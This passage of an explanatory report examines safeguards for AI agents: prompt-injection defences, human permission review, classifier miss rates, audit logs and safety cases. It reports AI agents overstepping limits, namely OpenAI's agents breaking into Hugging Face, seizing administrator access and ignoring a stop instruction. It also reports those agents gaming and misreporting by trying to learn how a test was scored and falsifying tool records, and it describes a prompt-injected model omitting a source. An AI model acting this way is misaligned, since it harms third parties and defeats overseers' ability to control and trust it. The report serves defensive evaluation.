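Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the plan before the agent starts. It translates the planning model's program into a map of every path the program could take, then uses a program called a model checker to look for a path that breaks a rule. For example, one rule lets an agent in a security centre disconnect a computer only after the response team has approved. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent was about to disconnect the computer, possibly after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at once and sends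 the planning model the path that broke the rule, so that it can try again. The map deliberately includes some paths through loops that the program could never take, so the checker will sometimes reject a safe plan.

### Has anyone put CaMeL into a product?

According to an article in SC Media, no mainstream agent harness has adopted CaMeL or the split between two models. The five harnesses named in the article are Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The article is undated but refers to a study from April 2026.

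This claim depends on knowing how five products work inside, and the article doesn't explain how the writer checked. The writer works for Sophos, a security company, and goes on to recommend other measures that customers can take now, so a gap in the market helps the writer's case. However, a single vendor with a working product could refute the claim, and the drawbacks shown in the benchmarks make it plausible. Coding agents constantly read a file or an error message to decide what to do next, and a plan written in advance works badly for that.

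The statement is about well-known harnesses, so it doesn't rule out the use of CaMeL or FIDES in smaller products or companies' internal systems. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, and Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, now lists AI Sequrity Company as his affiliation. A buyer who hears that an email assistant "uses CaMeL" should ask which parts it has, because an assistant with two models but no tags or policies still has the weakness that CaMeL was designed to fix.

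### Working back from an answer to its source

Many assistants list the sources of an answer, and a seller may present the list as traceability. Suppose the email assistant writes that a supplier's bank details have changed and cites a message from the supplier. The citation is *correct* if the message contains that claim, and *faithful* if the assistant relied on the message to make it.

A citation can be correct without being faithful, meaning that the source supports the answer but may not be where the model got it. The assistant may have read the details first in a stranger's email, accepted them, and then looked for a more reputable source that contained them. Or the supplier's message may itself have quoted the stranger. In either case, a reader who opens the cited message will find the details there and conclude that all is well. The model generates its citations the same way as the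 rest of its answer, so they are claims about its sources rather than a record of what influenced it. In EchoLeak, the model followed an instruction in the hostile email to leave that email out of its references.

Influence is a question of cause and effect, and the natural test is to remove an input and run the agent again. If the answer changes without the stranger's email, the email probably mattered. Three things complicate this test:

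- A model's output varies between runs, so each comparison needs several repetitions.
- Two emails may contain the same claim. Removing either one changes nothing, and the test would wrongly clear both.
- Removing every possible combination soon becomes impractical. With 20 emails there are 20 ways to remove one and 190 ways to remove two, but more than a million combinations in all.

Some defences use attribution to judge an action before the agent takes it. *CARI* (2026) names AttriGuard, which checks whether untrusted content caused a proposed tool call. MELON, which compares two runs of the agent, uses a similar idea, and adaptive attacks usually beat it. An attacker who knows how the check works can try to fool both the check and the agent. These defences should therefore have to pass the same adaptive tests as filters.

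Information flow control avoids having to guess which inputs influenced a response. FIDES assumes that everything the model has read may have influenced it, and labels the response accordingly. This errs on the safe side when the purpose is to block an action, but it is little help to an investigator, because the list of possible influences would include everything in the agent's context.

Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that combines the two approaches. It estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model rewrite the response from those messages alone. Even if the estimate was wrong, the new response can draw only on the selected messages, so its label can be based on them. A hostile message might still have affected which messages were selected. An email assistant could do the same with its citations, rewriting each answer from only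 the cited messages and warning the owner if the bank details change.

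## Permission prompts in coding agents and what human review catches

Both CaMeL and Meta's Rule of Two can fall back on a person's approval. How much this adds to an assurance depends on how often the person would refuse a harmful action. Most of the data on this comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than other agents.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the share had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure covers actions users had exempted from approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

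Anthropic has reduced the number of prompts in two ways. One is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the folders the agent can change and the servers it can reach. The agent works within those limits without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

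The other is auto mode, in which a classifier decides instead of the user. Anthropic made it the starting mode on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

### Why an approval rate does not measure detection

Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer refuses 7% of all requests and catches half of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the reviewer refuses about 700, and on average half of one refusal is of a harmful request. In general,

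refusal rate = (share harmful × detection rate) + (share harmless × share of harmless requests refused).

When about 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, raising the detection rate from 0 to 100% adds only 0.01 percentage points to the refusal rate. A reviewer who catches every harmful request and one who catches none can both have an approval rate of 93%, so that rate provides almost no evidence about detection (an evidential weight of about 1).

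For the same reason, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, but if almost all requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve even more. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Users probably give plans more thought, but many of those rejections may only mean that the user preferred another approach. Measuring how often users catch harmful requests requires knowing which requests were harmful.

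### What people catch when researchers know the answer

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Approving the command had no effect, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

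Other, smaller studies have looked at different kinds of review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people programmed with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the visible tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the request. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) judged whether an agent's finished web research was correct, which it was half the time. Those in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) watched recordings of a web agent on pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example by hiding important terms.

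| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | Refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%) |
| Yan, approving each action | About a third of 113 | Blocked roughly 60% of unrequested actions |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | 12 | Judged 73% or 77% of results correctly, depending on the interface |
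| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | 22 | Avoided 25% to 100% of manipulations, depending on the type |

The 60% is an estimate from Yan's other figures. Participants who set standing rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, and those who approved each action blocked 20 percentage points more.

These tasks differ too much to rank the results, but the share of bad cases probably explains part of the spread in results. People who see seven bad actions in 18 soon learn to look for them. A real reviewer may see thousands of harmless requests before a harmful one, so Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use.

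Supervision can still help. In the study of manipulative pages, people avoided 10 of the 16 types of manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, and two types less often. Some of the improvement came from the agent, which the researchers chose because it was the most resistant of those they tested. Participants also noticed fewer manipulations while supervising. They often avoided harm by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, which doesn't work against an attack that looks normal.

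### Automation bias and warning fatigue

Psychologists studied the same problem in older machines. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a reliable system less closely, and that they tend to accept a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence (automation bias). People also pay less attention to a security warning each time it recurs, according to studies described in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

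Anthropic's experiment shows a similar decline. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

Reviewers often don't realise that they have missed something. In the programming study, participants missed 43 hidden defects and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those cases. An improved display can make reviewers more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that listed each requirement of the task beside the supporting evidence. It made a negligible difference to accuracy, with 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the interface and 35 without it. But when participants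 wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the interface and 3.6 without it. A seller's statement that its reviewers feel confident is therefore weak evidence that they catch problems.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make developers review an agent's actions carefully. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Perhaps they use agents more heavily, but a survey can't show the cause.

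### Errors of the classifier that replaces the user

In auto mode, Claude Code carries out some actions without a check, including reading files and editing files within the project. The classifier checks most of the others. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly.

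Anthropic measured its errors on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in staff sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's authorisation | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the 17% is compatible with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

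In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent should go. It missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, far above Anthropic's figure of 17%. One reason is that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the tasks were so different. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since the spring 2026 test. A buyer should still ask for the miss rate on work like their own.

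The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers (89.0%), far more than the testers refused. Adding human review would have raised detection only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two kinds of review tended to fail on the same commands.

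Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, since auto mode lets its agents work longer without a person. It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

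Auto mode's best test result is the least informative about how well it works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test three Claude models against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with the permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic has solved the problem.

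### When human review deserves weight

The reviewer has to see the real action and where it came from. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which may name a script without showing what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking. Untrusted content can also shape what the reviewer sees, so the email assistant's harness should build the approval screen from the message it is about to send, not from the model's summary. The screen should show the full text, attachments and actual addresses, and list the emails the assistant read while writing the draft.

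Reviewers need time and skill. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although they may have spent some of the extra time fixing it. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The owner of a mailbox is well placed to recognise a forged resignation letter, but may not notice that an attached spreadsheet has a hidden column of salaries.

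Reviewers must also be free to refuse, and the agent must not be able to get around the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that some developers approve requests because they are under pressure to deliver, and points out that agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If the owner refuses to let the assistant email a file to a stranger, the harness should also stop it from sharing that file through a link.

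Human review has to happen before an action causes harm, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reliably undone. Software must enforce the pause, since an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

Finally, somebody should test the reviewers with planted requests that look like real harmful ones but do nothing if approved. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 hostile emails gets the assistant to propose sending private mail to an unapproved address. Reviewers would have to refuse 90% of those proposals to bring successful thefts down to the 1 in 10,000 that the seller claims. If they refused only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the rate would be 8.6 in 10,000. Even if reviewers caught all of 30 planted requests,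 the rule of three means their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the result would only just support the claim.

The planted cases should be spread over weeks of normal work, because thirty in one afternoon would put the reviewers on alert. Some should be attacks disguised as ordinary business, since attackers will try not to stand out.

Telling reviewers how they did may improve detection. In the programming study, participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round, saw how their solutions had performed, and resolved 51% in the second, though practice could explain part of the improvement. The effect of seeing a single failure may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between.

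### Rare approvals and fixed limits

People review best when they have few decisions to make and each one matters. An irreversible action, such as deleting a mailbox or sending a contract to a new address, justifies a few minutes of attention. The reviewer may also know things that aren't in any rule, such as whether the company really is changing its bank. Anthropic promotes auto mode but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

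For frequent actions, limits enforced by software are usually better than human review because reviewers get tired. Suppose an assistant sends 50 messages a day, two of them to new addresses. If the harness allows messages to known addresses and requires approval only for new ones, the owner makes two decisions a day instead of 50. An owner who also worries about forgeries like the resignation letter would have to approve messages to known addresses too, and would probably pay less attention to each.

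Limits on what an agent can access also have gaps. Anthropic notes that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent with free access to either could bypass the restriction on the other. An agent can also do damage within its limits, for example by deleting the wrong files in a folder it is allowed to change.

Asking users to write the limits may not work. Yan's participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came to them as prompts. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules. A vendor or administrator should therefore set firm defaults for the most dangerous actions.

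Another option is to change what the user reviews. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants. When people supervised through a plan, the agent attempted fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to stop such actions once they were under way did not improve as much. Approving a plan may therefore be a useful addition to a limit on the final step, but it is a poor replacement for one.

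### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge to:

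- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

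Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery.

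Article 14 probably doesn't cover an assistant that handles ordinary office mail, but using the same assistant to rank job applications would probably bring it under the high-risk rules. The article requires effective oversight, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require tests with planted cases. A buyer told that a product complies should still ask what share of planted cases the reviewers caught.

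## Copilot's missing log entries and the Hugging Face investigation

When limits and human review fail, the owner of an email assistant needs to find out what it read and sent. Sellers offer an audit log, a record of what the agent read, decided and did, as proof that the owner can do this. Microsoft 365 Copilot's log for a time lacked some of the entries an investigator would need most. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two companies and an outside team used retained records to reconstruct most of the attack.

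### The file reads that Copilot did not log

Copilot normally leaves an entry in the customer's audit log when it opens a file to answer an employee's question. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, was testing a product that used these entries and noticed that some were missing. According to his account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot could summarise a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. This sometimes happened by chance, but an employee could also cause it deliberately. Someone about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without the log showing it.

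Other accounts describe the gap slightly differently. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) places the gap in the contents of log events for files stored in SharePoint Online, and heise online's *AI assistant* mentions an empty log entry. Copilot may therefore have recorded that a conversation took place but not which file Copilot used. An investigator who searches the log for the salary file to find out who read it finds nothing either way.

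Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. On 2 August Microsoft told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. It rated the flaw "important" but gave it no CVE number, saying that customers had nothing to install. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Customers who heard about it probably learned of it from Korman's article of 19 August or the press. Most of these details come from Korman alone, though heise also reports that Microsoft informed neither customers nor the public. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same flaw a year earlier.

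A buyer who inspected Copilot's log that summer would have found many correct entries and no sign that others were missing. A company that had cleared an employee because the log contained no entry for a file would have needed to reopen the question, but it would not have known to do so unless someone told it.

### What the Hugging Face records could show

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their ability to attack software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting the company's security records helped detect the intrusion. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), its staff recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. They reconstructed the actions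 from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, then compared them with logs from Hugging Face's platform.

OpenAI had separate records. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an online account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. These matches connected the two cases.

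The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and to about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning.

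| Finding | Records behind it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main message board | Messages, traced to transcripts | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Actions and reasoning, sorted by a language model | The model made mistakes |
| Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored | Reasoning and messages | The model that selected the examples may have read them too charitably |
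| No agent tried to alert a person | A search of every transcript | Some activity is missing from the transcripts |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool records | Results that didn't match the commands | Subtler falsification might leave no sign |

Hugging Face's own logs could show what the attacking agents did to its systems, but not that they were hoping to cheat on a test. Finding that out required access to the agents' reasoning, which a company using somebody else's model usually can't see.

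The researchers also tested how complete their evidence was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With this set, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable agent behind six more. METR concludes that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although a sample of 100 alone can support a lower limit of only about 95%.

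The larger set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The researchers learned only on this last visit that agents had successfully falsified tool records.

### What the investigators could not establish

The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates were usually good, but the order of some events remained uncertain. For example, three agents seem to have falsified tool records before the technique became widely known, but errors in the estimated times might explain this.

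When an agent's working environment reset, the latest part of its transcript was lost, and other transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons. METR couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, or say whether they would otherwise have succeeded in cheating. It also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed much, partly because it saw no deletion succeed.

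Another weakness was that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because nobody could read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol made errors that the researchers didn't notice for some time. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the researchers.

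OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found falsified results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a grader would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI's monitors may use a different log, but this isn't clear from either report. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but roughly 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false record of an action.

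### What a useful log holds

These gaps suggest what an investigator would want from the email assistant's log. Suppose that private mail has reached a stranger.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Input and its origin | Did the owner ask for this, or did a stranger's email? |
| Model and policy version | Which model acted, and under which rules? |
| Tool call with arguments | Exactly what did the assistant send, and to whom? |
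| Result | Did the mail server accept the message, or did something block it? |
| Identity used | Whose account or access token did the assistant use? |
| Approval | Who or what allowed the action, and what did they see? |
| Time | What had the assistant already read by then? |

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES already label the origin of data, so their harness can save those labels with each action. For other agents, the harness needs to save at least a list of everything in the model's context at the time of each action, including the tool descriptions. The model's own list of sources can't replace this record, because in EchoLeak the model obeyed an instruction to leave a source out.

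The identity field is useful only if each agent has its own identity, because a log that identifies users by credential cannot distinguish between agents that share one. Many of OpenAI's agents used the same credential for the service that hosted their first message board.

Software that the agent cannot change should write the log. The transcripts could be falsified because agents had gained control of part of the system that ran their tool calls. The email assistant's harness can log each message it asks the mail server to send, and the mail server can keep its own log of what it sent. An attacker would then have to change both logs to hide a message.

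The log should also keep the model's output, because a rerun may give a different one and the model may no longer be available. METR could not question the main model in the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

### How hash chaining exposes later changes

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a slightly different text gives an unrelated one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

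h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Here is a log of three entries, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, read a message from a supplier | 7c1e |
| 2. 09:01, sent the price list to an outside address | b04a |
| 3. 09:05, archived the supplier's message | 2f9d |

Suppose someone later edits entry 2 to say that the price list went to a colleague. The edited entry gives a different fingerprint, say e681, which no longer matches b04a. If the culprit replaces b04a with e681, entry 3 stops matching, because its fingerprint depended on b04a. The culprit can recalculate that fingerprint too, perhaps as 91c3, making the chain consistent again. But if an outside party has kept a copy of 2f9d, the mismatch with 91c3 reveals the change. The copy also exposes the deletion of entries at the end. Without it, anyone who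 can rewrite the whole log can also rewrite the whole chain.

If the assistant sent the price list but the software never created entry 2, the chain runs straight from the supplier's message to the archiving, every fingerprint matches, and an inspector finds nothing wrong. A hash chain on Copilot's log would have passed inspection throughout the summer of 2025, despite the missing entries. A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it, so falsified tool results would have passed too.

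A harness can make omissions less likely by running each tool call only after saving its log entry. If the system crashes after saving the entry but before the call runs, the log may contain an action that never happened, which is usually a smaller problem than a missing entry for an action that did. This method covers only actions that pass through the harness.

### Three alerts and an attack that went ahead

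A log can help a company detect an attack and work out who was responsible, but it prevents nothing unless a person or program acts on it. OpenAI's monitoring produced three alerts around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

| Date of alert | Response |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders traced unusual network activity to the security test and its message board. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test. |
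| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took it offline and blocked the weakness, and tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | Responders investigated, stopped the tests, and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day. |

In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not allowed. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

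The account of the alerts comes from OpenAI. METR's review didn't cover how well OpenAI responded or how well its safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period started on 26 June, but nearly all of its transcripts date from 7 July or later.

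OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate. In any case, an alert had reached its staff two weeks before the breach, and they did not decide to stop the work.

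An hour might have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took nearly 13 hours to expand their control from one machine to several clusters. But an hour is far too slow to stop an email, so an alert about the email assistant may prevent a later theft but not the first. If an alert automatically suspends the assistant before a message leaves, it works as a filter, and the seller should report how many attacks it misses and how much ordinary work it interrupts.

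### How to test a log

The most direct test is to perform a list of known actions and count how many are missing from the log. The tester keeps the list separately and checks every field, since an entry without the file name would not have helped Korman. If the log omits 1% of file reads at random, a test of 300 reads has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry, by the rule of three.

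Random gaps in a log are easier to detect than Copilot's, which depended on how the user phrased the request. A tester might have found a perfect entry for each of 300 identical requests, while an employee who knew the right phrasing could have hidden every read. Testers should therefore vary the wording, the type of file and how the agent reaches it, and try to get the agent to act without leaving an entry.

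An inspector can also check a log against another record of the same events, as METR did when it traced messages to transcripts. For the email assistant, the inspector could take 100 messages from the mail server's list and look in the log for the tool call that produced each one. This method needs no planted actions and works on past activity, but it can't find actions missing from both records.

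Another test is to reconstruct a past session from its log. One person uses the assistant for an hour and secretly records the screen. Weeks later, a second person gets only the log and tries to work out what the assistant read, what it sent and who approved it. Their answers are then compared with the recording. The time they take matters too. The Hugging Face records were nearly complete, but interpreting them took three visits and an enormous amount of computing.

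The tester times the alert by making the assistant attempt something forbidden but harmless, such as sending a dummy file to an unapproved test address. The tester should measure the time until someone stops the assistant, not just until a notification appears. The 27 June alert at OpenAI would have failed this test, although it would have passed one that checked only for a notification. Some attempts should take place at night or at weekends.

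These tests need repeating after updates. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a separate gap in Microsoft's tool for building agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four types of administrative action, including changes to how agents were shared and to their logging. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four later became unreliable again and still was when Datadog published in March 2026. A customer who had tested only once, in October, would have missed the later failures.

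### Full logs copy the data they protect

A complete log of the email assistant would contain every message it read, every draft and every attachment. That amounts to a second copy of the mailbox, often stored where more people can see it. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting such content in a general audit log would be a major privacy violation, and that an attacker who took over one administrator's account could collect all of it. Splunk sells software for analysing logs, so it has little reason to exaggerate the danger of keeping them.

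Leaving message content out of the log protects privacy but weakens the investigation. If the log records only "read message 4,117, sent message 4,118" and somebody has deleted message 4,117, an investigator can't see what instructions it contained. Storing a fingerprint of the message would let the investigator confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but not recover a lost one. Someone with the fingerprint of a short, predictable text, such as a salary or a yes-or-no answer, could also work out the text by trying the likely values. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

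One compromise is to split the log. Administrators can see times, identities, recipients, approvals and fingerprints, while the contents are encrypted in a separate store that two people must agree to open. The system records each opening and deletes the contents sooner than the rest of the log. The company still has to choose how long to keep the contents. If it deletes them after 30 days and discovers a theft after 60, it will know where the mail went but may never learn which email caused the theft.

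### What the EU AI Act requires

Like Article 14, the Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the organisations using it to monitor how it works. The article doesn't list the fields to record for most systems, but for remote biometric identification the logs must include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

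Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

The postponement that delayed Article 14 also covers these duties, so they start on the same two dates, in December 2027 and August 2028.

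Microsoft keeps the audit logs it collects for other companies' AI applications for 180 days under its pay-as-you-go billing. That is at least a day short of the six months required for high-risk systems, so a customer with such a system would have to keep its own copy or arrange a longer period. Six months may also be too short to investigate a slow leak, and Copilot's logging gap went unfixed for about a year after Bargury disclosed it.

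The articles leave most of the technical detail to standards. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970 on logging for AI systems, and European standards bodies have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A seller who claims to follow either should say which draft or edition it used. Following a European standard gives a legal presumption of conformity with the Act only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. None of the three articles requires a provider to measure how many events its log misses, so a buyer has to ask for that figure.

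## An assurance case for an email assistant, worked through

An assurance case is a written argument that an email assistant is safe enough to use. A red-team test can show how often the assistant fails, and an audit log can show what happened when it did, but neither is such an argument. The case starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence and the smaller claims together support the top one.

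### Where assurance cases come from

Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" means that somebody has to choose a tolerable rate of harm. Because the argument applies to a given context, a case written for one customer may not hold for another with different permissions.

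Buhl, Sett and colleagues note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. A British nuclear operator, for example, must produce a safety case and keep it up to date as a condition of its site licence.

Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, for use by developers and in government regulation. In the same year, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the AI is unable to cause the harm, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could cause the harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and wrote that a full one could run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an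 upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

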